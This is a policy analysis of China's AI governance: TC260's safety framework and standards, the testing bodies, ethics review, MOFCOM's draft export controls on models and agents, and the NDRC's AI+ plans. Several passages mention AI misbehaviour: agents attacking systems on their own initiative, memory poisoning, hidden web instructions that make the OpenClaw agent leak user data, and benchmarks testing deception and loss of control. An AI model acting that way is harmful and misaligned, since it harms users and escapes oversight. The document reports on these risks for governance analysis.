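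Agents receive the most new material, including a nine-page appendix in the Chinese text on managing their risks. TC260 sorts these risks by the parts of an agent that can fail: its identity and permissions, its planning, the tools it calls and its memory. An attacker might hijack an agent's credentials or plant false information in its memory that distorts a later decision. In a separate passage on cyberattacks, TC260 warns that even an agent nobody has hijacked could, while pursuing a legitimate task, form the intention to attack another system and carry out the attack alone. In a severe case, this might cause a large cyber incident without warning.

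The framework has no legal force of its own. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is "not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. Developers do not have to send anyone their results, and ignoring the framework does not in itself block a release.

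Officials involved in the work have acknowledged a gap between the list and actual testing. In a 2026 China National Radio report, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system of company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in the same report that regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails still had to be built up.

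### From the list of risks to standards

A risk on TC260's list matters more in practice once the committee turns it into a technical standard, because regulators and testing bodies can check products against a standard. Sheehan reports that Framework 2.0 serves as the roadmap for new batches of standards and that a new working group, WG9, leads many of them.

TC260 announced WG9 on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing had handled most of TC260's AI safety work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, lists Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as chair. The four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, MIIT's think tank CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology), a research institute of the police ministry, and the China Information Technology Security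 Evaluation Center, which outside researchers have long linked to the Ministry of State Security. Having the main rival testers on one committee may prevent them from writing contradictory standards, but it does not settle who has the authority to test.

At WG9's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. The priorities TC260 published four days later were more practical. They covered risk grading for AI applications, the maturity of companies' safety work, human-like companions, agents, guardrails and data protection. By the group's second plenary in May, members were discussing 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

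The work on agents shows how this system handles a risk. TC260 first published a 90-page research report that identified 11 threats, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, and matched them with countermeasures. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that most of these threats are near-term problems, but the countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. TC260 also released a draft practice guide for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026. A national standard on agent security was already in preparation.

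The standards differ widely in force and in how far they reach beyond content:

- The mandatory labelling standard concerns the origin of content and involves no test of what a model can do.
- The standard behind the CAC's filing tests is formally a recommendation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that China's first national standards on AI security, which TC260 completed in 2025, dealt with current harms and not with emerging frontier risks.
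- TC260's guideline on responding to AI emergencies is guidance, and it refers to frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.
- Standards on agents, guardrails and the grading of risks were among WG9's priorities for 2026.

As of December 2026, no mandatory national standard for testing models for hacking ability, biological misuse, deception or loss of control was publicly known. The quickest way to make such tests compulsory would probably be for the CAC to add them to the filing process, which it already controls.

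MIIT has a separate route to standards, so it can develop tests through its own institutes without waiting for TC260. Its ministry-level *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) covers standards for AI technology and for its uses across industry. The CAC co-wrote it under its Party name.

### The bodies that run tests

The table applies the same three questions to each test or review. "Not public" means that no public rule or report answers the question.

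| Test or review | What it covers | Compulsory? | Who sees the result? | Can failing stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC filing tests | Mainly forbidden content | Yes, for public services that can shape opinion | The company and the CAC | Yes |
| CNCERT's security work | Flaws in AI products, especially agents | No known duty to submit a model | The public, when CNCERT issues a warning | No known power to do so |
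| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | Content, attacks, agents and frontier risks | No known duty | CAICT; the public sees anonymous results | No known power to do so |
| New benchmark from an MIIT research centre | 31 risks, including leaks and false answers | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| State security ministry's cyber testing | Cyber vulnerabilities | Not public | Not public | Not public |
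| Ethics review | Risks of a research or development project | Yes, for projects within its scope | The reviewers; also the authorities for listed projects | It can stop the project |

CNCERT's role became visible in mid-March 2026, when it warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the OpenClaw agent leak a user's data, that the agent could misread what a user wanted, and that some plug-ins were malicious. It later wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. MIIT's vulnerability database had issued a warning on 5 February, and the Ministry of State Security published a guide a week after CNCERT's warning. Concordia AI records all three bodies' responses. OpenClaw was already widely used before any of them acted, so the episode is evidence of quick monitoring but not of testing before release.

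CAICT has gone furthest in testing for frontier risks. The early version of its benchmark, launched in 2024, had categories such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". But ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, found that the published update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. All fifteen models hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time.

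In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark, which adds frontier categories for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results of the year covered agents on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, a failure that a test of content alone would miss. Concordia AI points out that the test categories announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and that CAICT had not made clear when it would test the rest. Because CAICT publishes scores without company names, customers cannot use them to avoid a dangerous model, and companies with poor results suffer little embarrassment.

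Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a second institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, was recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to help build an AI safety benchmark. The centre argued in its notice that existing frameworks did not meet the need for a standard testing platform. The benchmark is to combine automated stress tests with human checks and to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

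According to the notice, the tests will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's content standard. The match suggests that the centre is building a better way to test for the existing list, although the notice also mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. None of the six dimensions mentions hacking ability, biological weapons or loss of control.

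The Ministry of State Security takes part in cyber testing, according to Sheehan, but less is known about this testing than about the other kinds. No public source shows which models the ministry examines, or whether developers may refuse. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the minister, Chen Yixin, has called for stronger AI security, and that Chinese authorities regard closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to national security. That concern gives the ministry an obvious reason to want to know what Chinese models can do too. MOFCOM's planned limits on AI cyber tools would not fill the gap, since they apply only when technology leaves China.

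Much of the testing therefore falls to the developers. MiniMax itself produced the alarming results for M4 and decided what to withhold. Other firms may test less thoroughly. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites people in the industry as saying that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. A company with that attitude has little reason to test for dangerous capabilities when the rules don't require it.

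Independent testers provide a partial check. Concordia AI runs a platform that evaluates frontier models on its own initiative and publishes its findings, but it has no power to delay a release. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed a permanent state centre to assess open-source models, because they think China's current means of assessing these models and tracking their spread are inadequate.

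The lack of compulsory tests also reflects official priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control over very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The summary adds that the think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government had not made up its mind about it. Framework 3.0, published months later, uses stronger language but did not change the legal position.

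### An association in place of a safety institute

The United Kingdom and the United States each set up a government AI safety institute to study and test advanced models. China has no direct equivalent. In 2024 the American government was planning the first meeting of an international network of such institutes for that November. Sheehan recounts that foreign contacts told China it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about AI safety then began pressing the government to create one.

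Departments competed during the summer and autumn over which would control the new body. The government eventually chose an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and the people involved include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. It debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

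The association is not formally part of the government. Sheehan and others heard that it is under the planning commission (NDRC), but no public document appears to confirm this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traced the association to a group of internationally connected experts who wanted a body that could discuss frontier risks abroad and still fit China's domestic politics. An association worked for this because no member had to give up its laboratory or its mandate to a rival.

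CnAISDA changes little for developers. Its members run important tests under their own names, and Sheehan finds it unclear whether the association adds to their power. No public rule requires companies to submit models to CnAISDA or allows it to hold back a release.

### Ethics review during development

Ethics review is the only compulsory procedure in this field that begins before a model exists. MOST led the early push for it, including the 2023 rules for all sciences. On 3 April 2026, MIIT and nine other agencies issued trial measures specifically for AI. Sheehan dates MIIT's lead to 2025, but the final text is dated 2026. Under Article 29, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, MOST still coordinates science ethics overall, while MIIT manages AI ethics with other departments. MIIT also leads on interpreting the measures, and the two ministries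 jointly list the projects that need outside experts.

The change fits the 2023 reform, which shifted MOST towards strategy. It also gives the main say over AI ethics to the ministry responsible for the industry's growth. The measures reflect both its ethics and growth roles, creating review centres that smaller companies can hire and encouraging research on tools for managing risk.

The measures apply to AI research and development in China that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A company doing such work must set up an ethics committee. The head of a project submits a plan that describes its purpose, data, algorithms, testing methods, expected uses and risks. At least five committee members must attend a full review. They consider, among other things, whether users can intervene in the system and whether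 the company has a plan for emergencies. Within 30 days the committee approves the project, asks for changes or rejects it. Geopolitechs interprets the review as a step a company must complete before the project starts.

Three types of project also need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that closely combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape social consciousness;
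- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health.

A private company applies to its provincial authority for this second review, while centrally owned enterprises apply to the ministry responsible for them. The experts have 30 days to reply, and the company's committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion. Together, the two reviews can take about two months, or longer in complex cases. After approval, the committee must normally review a listed project again at least every six months, and it can suspend or end the work.

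Suppose the start-up behind the invented chatbot Heron plans three new projects. An agent that runs a chemical plant on its own belongs to the third type and needs review by outside experts. A new public chatbot belongs to the second type, but Article 26 exempts a project from expert review if another procedure, such as generative AI filing, already makes ethical compliance a condition. If filing qualifies, the outside check moves from the start of development to just before launch, and becomes part of a system focused mainly on content. A model that searches for software flaws, for use only inside the company, needs no CAC filing and doesn't clearly fit any of the three types. The start-up's own committee would probably be the only body to review it.

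The public sees little of the results. Companies register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and submit annual reports, but the measures do not require them to publish any decision. Other statutes, including the data laws and the law on scientific progress, set the penalties.

The larger weakness is that the reviewers judge a plan and are not required by the measures to test the trained model, even though dangerous abilities may emerge only during training. Article 17 addresses this by requiring the head of a project to report any change in its risks promptly. A committee set up by the company itself must then decide whether to stop the work.

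## The Ministry of Commerce's control over AI technology leaving the country

A company that trains a model for one client in Singapore and never offers it to the Chinese public does not have to file with the CAC. But MOFCOM has authority over the transfer because the technology crosses the border.

The State Council's regulation on technology imports and exports defines a technology export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Its examples include assigning or licensing a patent, transferring technical secrets and providing technical services. For an AI company, the technology could be a model's weights, source code or training methods, or engineers' help in setting it up. A finished product usually doesn't count as a technology export. MOFCOM's spokesperson, answering reporters' questions about the new AI list, said that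 products made with the listed technologies fall outside it.

### Two systems of export control

MOFCOM runs two separate systems, and the new AI controls belong to the older one, the catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies under the Foreign Trade Law. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* includes the ministry's explanation of the catalogue from an earlier revision. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They may export other technologies freely but must register the contract. This ordinary contract registration predates the October 2026 export registration, which applies only to technologies on the draft list and must be completed before export.

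The other system rests on the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers military, nuclear and "dual-use" items. Dual-use items are goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. MOFCOM's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), issued jointly with the customs administration, lists which of these items have needed a licence since 1 January 2026. The list follows the customs tariff as well as the dual-use rules, so a port officer can match a shipment to an entry, but model weights sent over the internet do not pass through a port.

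The dual-use system also lets MOFCOM single out foreign buyers. According to Han Kun (2026), the ministry placed 20 entities on a watch list because it could not verify the end users or end uses of the goods they bought. Chinese companies may still sell dual-use items to them, but only with an individual licence and a stricter review. The technology catalogue classifies exports by technology and, in some AI entries, by use. It lists no foreign entities, which fits the spokesperson's statement that the revision targets no country, region or entity.

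### The TikTok precedent

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. On 28 August, while ByteDance was negotiating with possible buyers, MOFCOM and MOST revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. The new restricted items included personalised information services based on data analysis, a description that fits the algorithm TikTok uses to choose videos for each user. The revision took effect the same day and named no company. ByteDance said it would follow the rules, and in September applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau for an export licence.

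From then on, no buyer could obtain the algorithm without the Chinese government's consent. This gave MOFCOM a say over the component that made the business worth buying, although it had not forbidden the sale. Officials can delay a deal as effectively as a ban would by neither granting nor refusing an application.

### Talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

By mid-2026 officials were considering limits on whole models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) relays a July Reuters report that Chinese authorities had met with major technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the model developer Z.ai. They discussed possible restrictions on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne does not identify the authorities, so it is unclear whether MOFCOM took part.

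The draft list MOFCOM published in October was milder than what was discussed in July. The July talks concerned access, but the draft does not restrict access through apps and APIs. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, reported that officials had begun preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and had consulted leading companies. Two lawyers from the Dacheng firm who joined the discussions told the account that the limits in some AI entries had changed repeatedly since an early version, and that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns.

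The industry may have persuaded officials not to restrict access, or officials may be saving the idea for a separate rule. The draft doesn't prevent them from restricting access later.

### Registration now, licences later

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and MOST issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The announcement also orders companies to register exports of those technologies while the proposal is pending.

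The proposal does not require anyone to obtain a licence until a final list takes effect, so a company does not yet need one merely because a model crosses a proposed limit. The public could comment on the technologies, the numerical limits and the planned exemptions until 15 November. The ministries set no date for the final list and do not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

The duty to register, however, began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers exports that had started but were not complete, as Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). A company registers on a MOFCOM website, where it identifies itself and the recipient and gives the destination, the technology, the intended use and the expected price. It can use one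 form for several technologies that go to one recipient in a single export, but should in principle file separate forms for other exports.

Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers mention a waiting period or a power to refuse a registration. Based on the wording, a company can go ahead once it has submitted a complete form. It must also judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, so it bears the risk of a mistake.

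Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm quoted by China Money Network, said the duty goes beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals. If a Singapore holding company bought control of a company that owns a listed model, the model's owner would have to register the change even if all its engineers and servers stayed in China. Rong links the tighter rules to Meta's attempted purchase of the agent developer Manus, which MOFCOM helped investigate.

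MOFCOM may have a stronger power than requiring registration. The spokesperson based the registration duty on Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law and said that the ministries acted "with approval", without naming who gave it. The law has long allowed MOFCOM, with the State Council's approval, to temporarily restrict or prohibit the export of a technology that is not yet in the catalogue. If a registration revealed an export that alarmed officials, they could probably stop it without waiting for the final list.

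### The AI technologies on the draft list

The table gives the main AI entries as Rong, Yuyuan Tantian and MOFCOM's spokesperson describe them.

| Field | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models that provide services after training on China's core data | Models that provide services after training on important data; models that meet any one of three tests of size or capability |
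| Agents | High-performance agents specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that reach set levels of performance |
| Cyber tools | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Chips and clusters | None | Design of AI processors; high-speed links between the chips or machines of large computing clusters |

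The data entries apply to models of any size. "Important data" is a legal category for data that could harm national security or the public interest if it leaked, and "core data" is the most sensitive class. Other authorities besides MOFCOM help decide which data belongs in each. A 7-billion-parameter model that a power company trained on sensitive grid data could need a licence, or might not be exportable at all, while a model a hundred times larger trained only on public web pages might be exported freely.

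Yuyuan Tantian explains that a sufficiently capable agent is restricted by default, but prohibited if it is specially or mainly for one of the sensitive uses in the table. A Chinese company could therefore apply for a licence to export an agent that manages warehouses, but not one built to run a national power grid.

Rong lists three performance levels, any one of which is enough to restrict an agent:

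- It can split a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80 percent accuracy in the splitting and 90 percent success on the subtasks.
- It can coordinate at least 60 agents working at the same time, with at least 85 percent consistency, in no more than twice the time a single agent would need.
- It can use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one at least 90 percent of the time and succeeding at least 90 percent of the time when it combines three or more.

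An agent's score against these figures depends on the tasks used to test it. An agent might complete 93 percent of its subtasks when it books business travel and 60 percent when it repairs factory software. Unless MOFCOM specifies a set of test tasks, an exporter and an official could measure the same agent honestly and disagree about whether it needs a licence.

The cyber entries are the closest the draft comes to controlling a dangerous capability directly. MOFCOM's spokesperson said non-state groups could use such technologies to attack critical infrastructure or get around a country's defences, and that one aim of the restrictions was to keep AI under human control. The spokesperson did not make clear whether the entries cover only specialised tools or also general models that are good at the same work. MiniMax's M4 can find software flaws, so on a broad reading it contains restricted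 technology whatever its size. If it can also write and vary attack code, its full version could not be exported under that reading. A narrow reading would exclude the most capable hacking systems, even though officials wrote the entries with hacking in mind.

The chip entries show the ministry protecting an industry that still depends on foreign factories. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions design technology for 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips, which combine several pieces of silicon side by side or in layers. A strict control would prevent Chinese companies from sending these designs to manufacturers abroad, so the ministry plans automatic licences for companies that have their chips made overseas.

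### Three tests for a large model

A model that has never used sensitive data is still restricted if it was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of compute, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, roughly 7 percent of the 10^26 FLOP limit. To reach the limit, it would have to train on about 417 trillion tokens, or keep the same data and use about 556 billion parameters for each token. If the whole model has 1.2 trillion parameters, it is also under the parameter limit, but it would still be restricted if it ranked in the global top ten.

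Rong puts Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which is below the limit, but Rong counts it among the global top ten.

A developer knows how many parameters its model has before training begins, but the amount of compute is a little less certain. The formula covers a single run over a fixed body of text. Many developers then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, and they may also use other models to produce training data. A model close to the 10^26 FLOP limit could exceed it if MOFCOM counts this additional compute.

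The two size limits are clear and measurable, but the ranking test still leaves companies with a lot of guesswork about what regulators want. Yuyuan Tantian presents all three tests as clear, measurable standards that remove this guesswork, but neither it nor Rong names the ranking that officials would use, and a model can be sixth in the world at mathematics and fourteenth at programming. It is also unclear whether three versions of one American model take up three of the ten places.

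A model's rank can change even if the model stays the same. If two competitors released better models, a model in ninth place would drop to eleventh, and its developer might no longer need the licence it had applied for. An unreleased model has no public rank, yet its developer must know whether it is restricted before exporting it. MOFCOM could reduce these problems by naming a testing body and using the model's rank on the date of the application.

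The top-ten ranking test does have one advantage over a fixed number, because it adjusts automatically as the most capable models change. As developers get more from less computing power, fewer of those models will need 10^26 FLOP, and the fixed limit will cover fewer of them. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but a list that officials update by hand is likely to lag behind the models.

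### Where access ends and transfer begins

The table applies the spokesperson's answers to the usual ways of taking a model abroad.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment once the list takes effect |
|---|---|
| Lets people abroad use it through an app, a website, an API or a software subscription | Outside the controls |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
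| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| Publishes its weights for the first time | Apparently an export, with an automatic licence available |
| Passes on weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

An overseas API can involve both access and transfer. Suppose a Chinese company serves its European customers from a data centre in Frankfurt. Copying a restricted model to Frankfurt is an export, although the customers' queries are not. The company could use an automatic licence if the servers belong to its own cloud. The spokesperson extended this easier treatment to "other" situations of relatively controllable risk, which might or might not include machines rented from Amazon or Microsoft, where the Chinese company operates the model but a foreign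 company owns the hardware.

Lightweight versions do not fit the transfer test neatly, because their weights leave China and are stored on foreign users' phones. MOFCOM probably accepts this because a small model reveals little about the large model it is based on. But the spokesperson did not say how small a "lightweight" model must be or what counts as a device. A model small enough to run on a powerful workstation may be quite capable, and a company could call it on-device software while an official called it local deployment abroad.

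Because the list does not restrict API access, it also does little to prevent foreign misuse of a model that stays in China. A criminal abroad could use an API to ask a Chinese model to help find a software flaw, and no controlled export would take place. The provider can at least detect the request, refuse it or close the account, which it cannot do once someone else has the weights. Foreign developers can also train their own models on the API's answers, copying some of the Chinese model's abilities without obtaining the model itself.

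The exemption may not cover prohibited models. The spokesperson applied it to restricted models and did not mention prohibited ones. A company that trained a model on core data may therefore not be allowed to offer it to foreigners through an API.

### Whether the first upload of weights is an export

The exclusion for public technology in Announcement No. 48 protects people who copy a published model, but it may not protect the developer who first publishes it. Since MOFCOM plans automatic licences for open-sourcing, the first upload of a restricted model probably counts as an export. The spokesperson said that companies with such licences could "basically" export as soon as they declare. The draft therefore seems to mean that a developer must declare the model before publishing it and will receive a licence almost immediately. After publication, anyone may pass the weights on.

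This matters little for models that have already been released openly. Rong expects no real restriction on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full weights are public, or on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exclusion does not cover it. The exclusion applies to a particular published technology, not to its developer, so the successor to an open model starts out private and needs its own declaration. The capabilities that MiniMax withheld from the public release of M4 also remain private, however the published part is treated.

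An automatic licence could not cover a technology in the prohibited category, because no licence exists for those. If a developer uploaded a prohibited model by mistake, the upload could be illegal while the public-domain exclusion covered everyone who then downloaded and shared the model. MOFCOM could punish the developer, but it could have controlled the model effectively only before the upload.

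It is less clear whether the interim registration duty covers uploading an open-source model. Licensing a technology for use abroad is one trigger, and an open-source licence gives anyone in any country permission to use the model. But officials seem to have designed the registration form for a contract between two companies. The form has fields for a recipient, a destination and an expected price, while an uploaded model is free and has no particular recipient.

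### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

The clearest sign of how the duty works in practice is the report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. The Chinese text by Yuyuan Tantian says that the companies smoothly completed the registration procedure, as well as their open-sourcing and overseas licensing. It does not mention anyone giving permission. Some English accounts make the registration sound like an authorisation. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, presented the companies as having passed the controls, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* called the result an approval.

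Registration appears to be quick. The duty began on 16 October, and by 22 October the account had reported that both companies were registered. Both then published and licensed their technology, which suggests that MOFCOM did not use registration to hold them back.

The report proves little else, and it names no models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was already public and therefore outside the announcement's scope, so DeepSeek either registered something newer or filled in the form as a precaution. Both companies are national champions, and a state-affiliated account had good reason to publicise their success while foreign customers were nervous. A small company with a sensitive export might have a different experience. MiniMax's registration may not cover M4, which the company unveiled in December, because the form concerns a particular technology and use.

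### The relaxed and the alarmed readings

Official and state-affiliated sources present the controls as limited. Yuyuan Tantian said, in Stan's translation, that "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". The spokesperson said that the great majority of AI technologies would remain freely exportable. Analysts quoted by Global Times argued that the catalogue needs regular updates because China now exports technology as well as importing it, and that companies can still export restricted items if they follow the rules. Xu, who works for a consultancy in Berlin and has no obvious reason to defend Beijing, agreed that export control does not usually mean an export ban.

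Alarm about the draft centres on where policy is heading. Yuyuan Tantian itself acknowledged that people in markets and foreign policy circles were asking whether China was about to close the door on AI exports. Rong accepts that ordinary users and API customers will notice nothing, but still describes the draft as the start of a phase in which China puts "technological sovereignty" first. Wendy Cutler, an American trade expert quoted by China Money Network, saw the move as a sign of how fragile the US-China trade truce was and warned that Washington might respond with its own restrictions. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) treats the list as China's answer to the American chip controls that began in October 2022, although MOFCOM denies targeting any country.

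The two sides disagree mostly because they are describing different periods. The relaxed reading is right about what a company may do today. The registration process includes no stated power to refuse, API access is unrestricted, and the draft offers automatic licences for the activities Chinese AI companies depend on most. Yuyuan Tantian also noticed that MOFCOM explained what it would leave alone in more detail than what it would control, which would be unusual if it wanted to frighten exporters.

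The alarmed reading is more convincing about what the system would allow later. Once open-sourcing counts as an export, MOFCOM can move from automatic licences to individual review by changing a policy, without establishing a new principle. Registration also gives the ministry a record of who is sending which technology where. Although Yuyuan Tantian is reassuring overall, it says the system should let regulators identify and cut off transfers that could endanger national security. The July talks suggest that at least some officials have considered going further than the draft.

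A foreign company that depends on Chinese open models can keep using the weights it already has, but it risks not getting the next version. A company that licenses a closed Chinese model and runs it on its own servers is more exposed, because each new version could need another export licence.

The draft would also favor some foreigners over others. MOFCOM promises extra help for exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The same thresholds would apply to everyone, but members could find it easier to obtain a restricted technology. This fits poorly with the account's contrast between an American system that sorts countries into groups and a Chinese one based on neutral technical measures.

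### Who decides on a licence

Once the new list takes effect, the general procedure for restricted technologies should apply to any AI export that does not qualify for an automatic licence. Under the State Council's regulation, MOFCOM reviews applications with MOST and makes the decision, but measures the two ministries issued in 2009 delegate the daily work to the provinces. A company in Shenzhen or Hangzhou applies to its provincial-level commerce department. That department reviews the trade side, the local science and technology department reviews the technical side, and the commerce department decides within 30 working days.

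Approval at this point produces only a letter of intent, which the company must have before it may hold substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer or make binding promises. After the parties sign a contract, the company submits it, and officials have another 15 working days to check that it is genuine and issue the licence. The two reviews can take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations between them. Such a delay is a bigger problem for an AI model, which competitors may overtake within months, than for a chemical process that will stay useful for twenty years. Losing automatic licensing would therefore hurt the industry even if officials never refused an application.

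The formal division of work is probably a poor guide to who would decide a sensitive case. ByteDance sent its 2020 application to a city bureau, but nobody expected the bureau to decide TikTok's future. A provincial department that received an application for one of the country's ten best models would almost certainly consult the central government. Under the new registration system, companies already bypass the provinces by entering their exports directly on MOFCOM's central platform. Within the ministry, the bureau for security and control issued Announcement No. 48 and collected the comments on it.

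MOST's technical review could become more important with AI. A commerce official can check a buyer's name and a contract price, but not whether an agent completes 90 percent of its subtasks or whether a model ranks in the world's top ten. The local science departments that share the reviews may not be able to check this either. MOFCOM and MOST would then have to rely on the exporter's own figures or borrow testers from other bodies, such as the MIIT institutes that already run AI benchmarks. The Dacheng lawyers told Yuyuan Tantian that they now most want clearer operating guidance.

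The spokesperson who explained the solar entries said exporters must present their licences for foreign exchange, banking, tax and customs procedures. If MOFCOM applies the same practice to AI, a company that sells a restricted model without a licence could have trouble bringing the buyer's payment into China. Publishing open weights brings in no payment for a bank to hold up, so MOFCOM would depend on the developer to declare the release beforehand.

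## The planning commission as promoter and coordinator of AI

A Chinese company can file a chatbot with the CAC and register an export with MOFCOM without dealing with the NDRC. It is more likely to notice the NDRC's role earlier, when it looks for electricity, computing power, money or its first large customers.

The NDRC drafts China's economic plans and reports on them to the legislature every March, most recently in its *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026). It influences AI through planning, coordination and vetoes, which are easy to confuse. Planning means deciding what the state wants an industry to become and steering money and officials towards that goal. Coordination means getting other ministries to act consistently, without the power to do their work for them. A veto is the power to stop a particular company from doing a particular thing.

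| NDRC role | Form of influence | What it can do to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year and annual plans | Planning | Make its line of work a national priority, or leave it out |
| AI+ initiative | Planning and coordination | Bring it customers and pilot projects |
| National computing network | Planning and coordination | Affect where it finds computing power, and at what price |
| Energy review of large building projects | Veto, mostly in local hands | Stop or delay a data centre |
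| National Data Administration | Planning | Open or improve data for training |
| Unpublished role in AI policy | Coordination | Affect rules that other bodies write |
| Investment security review | Veto | Stop a foreign takeover |

Neither veto covers the release of a model.

### The AI+ initiative and the Five-Year Plan

The NDRC's clearest written mandate in AI comes from the State Council's August 2025 policy document, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. It promotes AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and "smart society" by 2035.

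The document does not define the penetration rate. If officials count every phone with a built-in assistant, China could pass 70 percent as people replace their old phones, even if most factories change little. AI is harder to adopt in factories. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, said in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) that the models are not the main obstacle in manufacturing. Factories have strict requirements for data and reliability, production varies from one factory to the next, and AI projects are expensive.

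To implement the initiative, the State Council says that the NDRC "shall strengthen overall coordination" and tells all regions and departments to adapt the initiative to their own conditions. It gives the NDRC no means of punishing a ministry that is slow to act.

More detailed plans for individual industries followed. Within weeks, the NDRC and National Energy Administration issued *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). The plan for factories, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

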